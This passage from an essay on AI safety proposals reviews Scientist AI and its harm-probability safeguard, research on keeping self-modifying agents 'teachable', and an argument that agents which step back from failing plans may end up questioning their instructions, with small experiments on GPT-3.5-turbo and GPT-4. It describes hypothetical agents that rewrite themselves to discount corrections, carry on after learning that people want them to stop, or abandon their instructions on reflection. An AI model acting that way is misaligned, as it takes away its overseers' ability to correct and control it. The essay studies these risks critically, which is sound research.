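If a system can understand the world without having goals, designers could try to build one that only understands. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of an AI system in the ways they describe only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence, limited ways to act and no goals. One part generates causal theories, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Given the system's theories, each question has only one correct probability, so an ideal system couldn't choose an answer because of the effects it would have.

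Training a system on human writing is a problem because people sometimes lie or make mistakes. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. Scientist AI would record that the company made this statement on a certain date, and would separately use all its evidence to judge whether the product is safe.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the safety argument for the system's main component, the Predictor. They require *consequence-invariant* training, in which the Predictor learns to explain a fixed set of data and gets no reward for what happens after someone uses its answers. The Predictor would therefore have no incentive to be sycophantic.

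The Predictor could also check the actions of other systems. Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm at 0.01 if the agent goes ahead and 0.001 if it doesn't. The proposed safeguard compares the log-odds of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], which are −4.60 with the patch and −6.91 without it, a difference of about 2.3. If the limit on the increase is 1, the safeguard blocks the patch.

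Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous even with this safeguard. Informally, they argue that a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training would coordinate them. Suppose a disaster required the Predictor to wrongly approve 20 separate actions, and that it had an independent 10% chance of error on each. The chance that it would approve them all would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if all 20 approvals depended on one false belief, such as one about a chemical, the chance could be as high as 10%. The theorem therefore assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the data about equally well. Bengio and colleagues argue for this assumption but do not measure how rare dangerous Predictors are.

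The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, even a perfectly honest Predictor can miss it. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from their claim. They describe what the step that separates statements from facts must achieve, but give no method for it.

When a forecast affects what it predicts, honesty alone may not determine which forecast to give. Suppose depositors will empty a bank if the Predictor announces that it will fail, and leave their money there if it announces that it won't. Either forecast would be accurate, so whatever leads the Predictor to choose one also decides whether the bank fails. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, partly to prevent subtle influence of this kind. For example, people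 could ask what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast.

The 2025 plan acknowledges that a user could also reintroduce goals by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some aim and having another program carry out the answers. Like the paperclip machine, the combined system would use an accurate model to pursue a goal that came from elsewhere. The plan relies on the safeguard, and on laws and treaties, to prevent this. Developers may also be slow to adopt the design because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes, safety-by-design methods usually depart from the standard way of training leading models.

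The Scientist AI proposal works only if a system can understand reasons to act without being motivated by them. If the internalists are right, a system that fully grasped the reasons for saving lives might acquire some motive to save them. Defenders of the proposal can answer that the Predictor only needs to know what people treat as reasons. By the same reasoning, a system's accurate predictions about human values are not evidence that it shares them.

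### Staying open to correction

The remaining proposals are for agents that have goals and might get them wrong. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that good behavior today is not enough to make an agent safe if it can rewrite itself. They call an agent *teachable* over a range of conditions if, after any sequence of permitted changes to itself, it can still take in new information from people and use it in both its hypotheses and its decisions. This information can include corrections, revised rules and new goals. An agent that learns that people want it to stop but carries on has used the information in its hypotheses but not in its decisions.

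An agent could become unteachable without being hostile to people. If it earns less reward whenever it follows a correction, it might rewrite its learning rule to give corrections less weight while continuing to improve at its task. It might also discard a concept such as consent because the concept doesn't help with the task, and then be unable to learn a general lesson from later corrections about consent.

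Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change to itself only if the change preserves or improves its performance and keeps it teachable enough. To test the second condition, auditors would give the agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behavior changed in new cases. The agent must not be able to rewrite this rule, so something outside the agent has to enforce it.

An experiment with a small classifier on artificial data illustrates the danger. Training stopped at a set limit in one condition and continued past it in the other, and both versions then received the same limited correction.

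| | Stopped at the limit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the gap between test and training loss nearly doubled and the gain from the correction fell by 12%. Both changes are in the direction Wang and colleagues expected, but they are smaller than the spreads reported for the separate averages, so they are weak evidence of a real effect. The classifier also didn't modify itself, since the researchers decided how long to train it. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy example and do not claim that it describes advanced systems.

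Teachability also doesn't guarantee that the lessons are good. If an agent's owners can correct it, a thief who gains control of the channel they use can change it just as easily. An agent that judges changes by its present goals also has a reason to resist being teachable, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents would, unless its goals include remaining correctable.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models expresses the hope that the models will endorse its values on reflection, which would give them a reason of their own to keep those values. Wang and colleagues would not consider a constitution sufficient for an agent that can modify itself. Such an agent could keep following the written principles in familiar tests while changing how it represents them, so that they no longer carried over to new situations or responded to correction.

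An agent's endorsement of its values doesn't show that they are good either. The paperclip maximiser endorses its own goal, so reflection leaves that goal unchanged, as it does several other features of an agent. The hope that reflection will improve a model's values is most reasonable when those values are already nearly right and the model treats its remaining conflicts as mistakes to correct. Such a model might think carefully about honesty and drop an exception it had picked up in training, but a model with different starting values could abandon honesty after equally careful thought.

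### When an agent steps back from its plans

Most current training doesn't aim for values that would survive such reflection. It aims for models that behave well in practice, which may be enough if they never reconsider why they do so. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, worry that this could change as models become better at long tasks. They reason as follows:

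1. Long tasks require an agent to notice when an approach isn't working and return to the goal behind it. They call this *stepping back*.
2. The ideal time to step back is whenever reconsidering some part of the plan would change what the agent does next. Doing so earlier wastes thought, and doing so later wastes effort on a plan the agent will abandon.
3. To be useful, the skill has to work in many kinds of task and at every level of a plan.
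4. Suppose an agent follows human instructions but would stop if it examined its reasons. Examining them would then change what it does next.
5. An agent that has fully learned the skill will therefore examine them, and stop following instructions.

For example, an agent writing a program may give up on one algorithm, then on the whole design, and finally ask whether it should be writing the program at all. The first two decisions make it more useful, but questioning the task itself could make it dangerous.

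The argument's weakest point is step 4, because an agent needs some standard for rejecting its instructions. If it follows them as a means to a higher goal, that goal can supply the standard. If it ultimately wants to follow them, reconsidering its plans will lead back to the same instructions. The worry is most serious for an agent whose values are a collection of habits that sometimes conflict, since it might settle the conflicts in a way nobody expected. Language models may well be such agents, since they learn to be helpful, honest and harmless from many separate examples.

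Lucassen and colleagues looked for early signs in two models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They gave the models quadratic equations that couldn't be solved by factoring, told them to start by factoring, and asked at intervals whether the model should change its method. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change shortly before it made one. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

In another test, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. Their choices sometimes formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone with cyclic preferences may pay for a series of swaps and end up with the card she started with. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

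These results fit the early steps of the argument but fall far short of its conclusion. Removing a cycle helps a player win at Dominion, so GPT-4 was correcting its choices to serve a goal it already had, not reconsidering the goal. The researchers also found that answers about whether to change methods varied noticeably with how the question was asked. A comparison of two models, both long superseded, can't establish a trend.

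People are a partial counterexample. They readily abandon a failing proof or go back for a forgotten key, yet many spend years in a career without asking whether they still want it, perhaps because a career seldom fails outright. But developers want AI systems to work on problems where most approaches fail, and an agent that keeps failing has more occasions to question the higher levels of its plan.

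Developers could try to train a model to step back and reconsider only the lower levels of a plan, or interrupt it when it starts to question its instructions. But a research agent that can't question its overall approach may work for weeks on a hopeless project, and a model that learns to avoid certain thoughts may also miss useful ones. A direct test would be to ask a capable model to resolve real conflicts among its instructions and values, let it reason for as long as it needs, and then check whether it still accepts correction.
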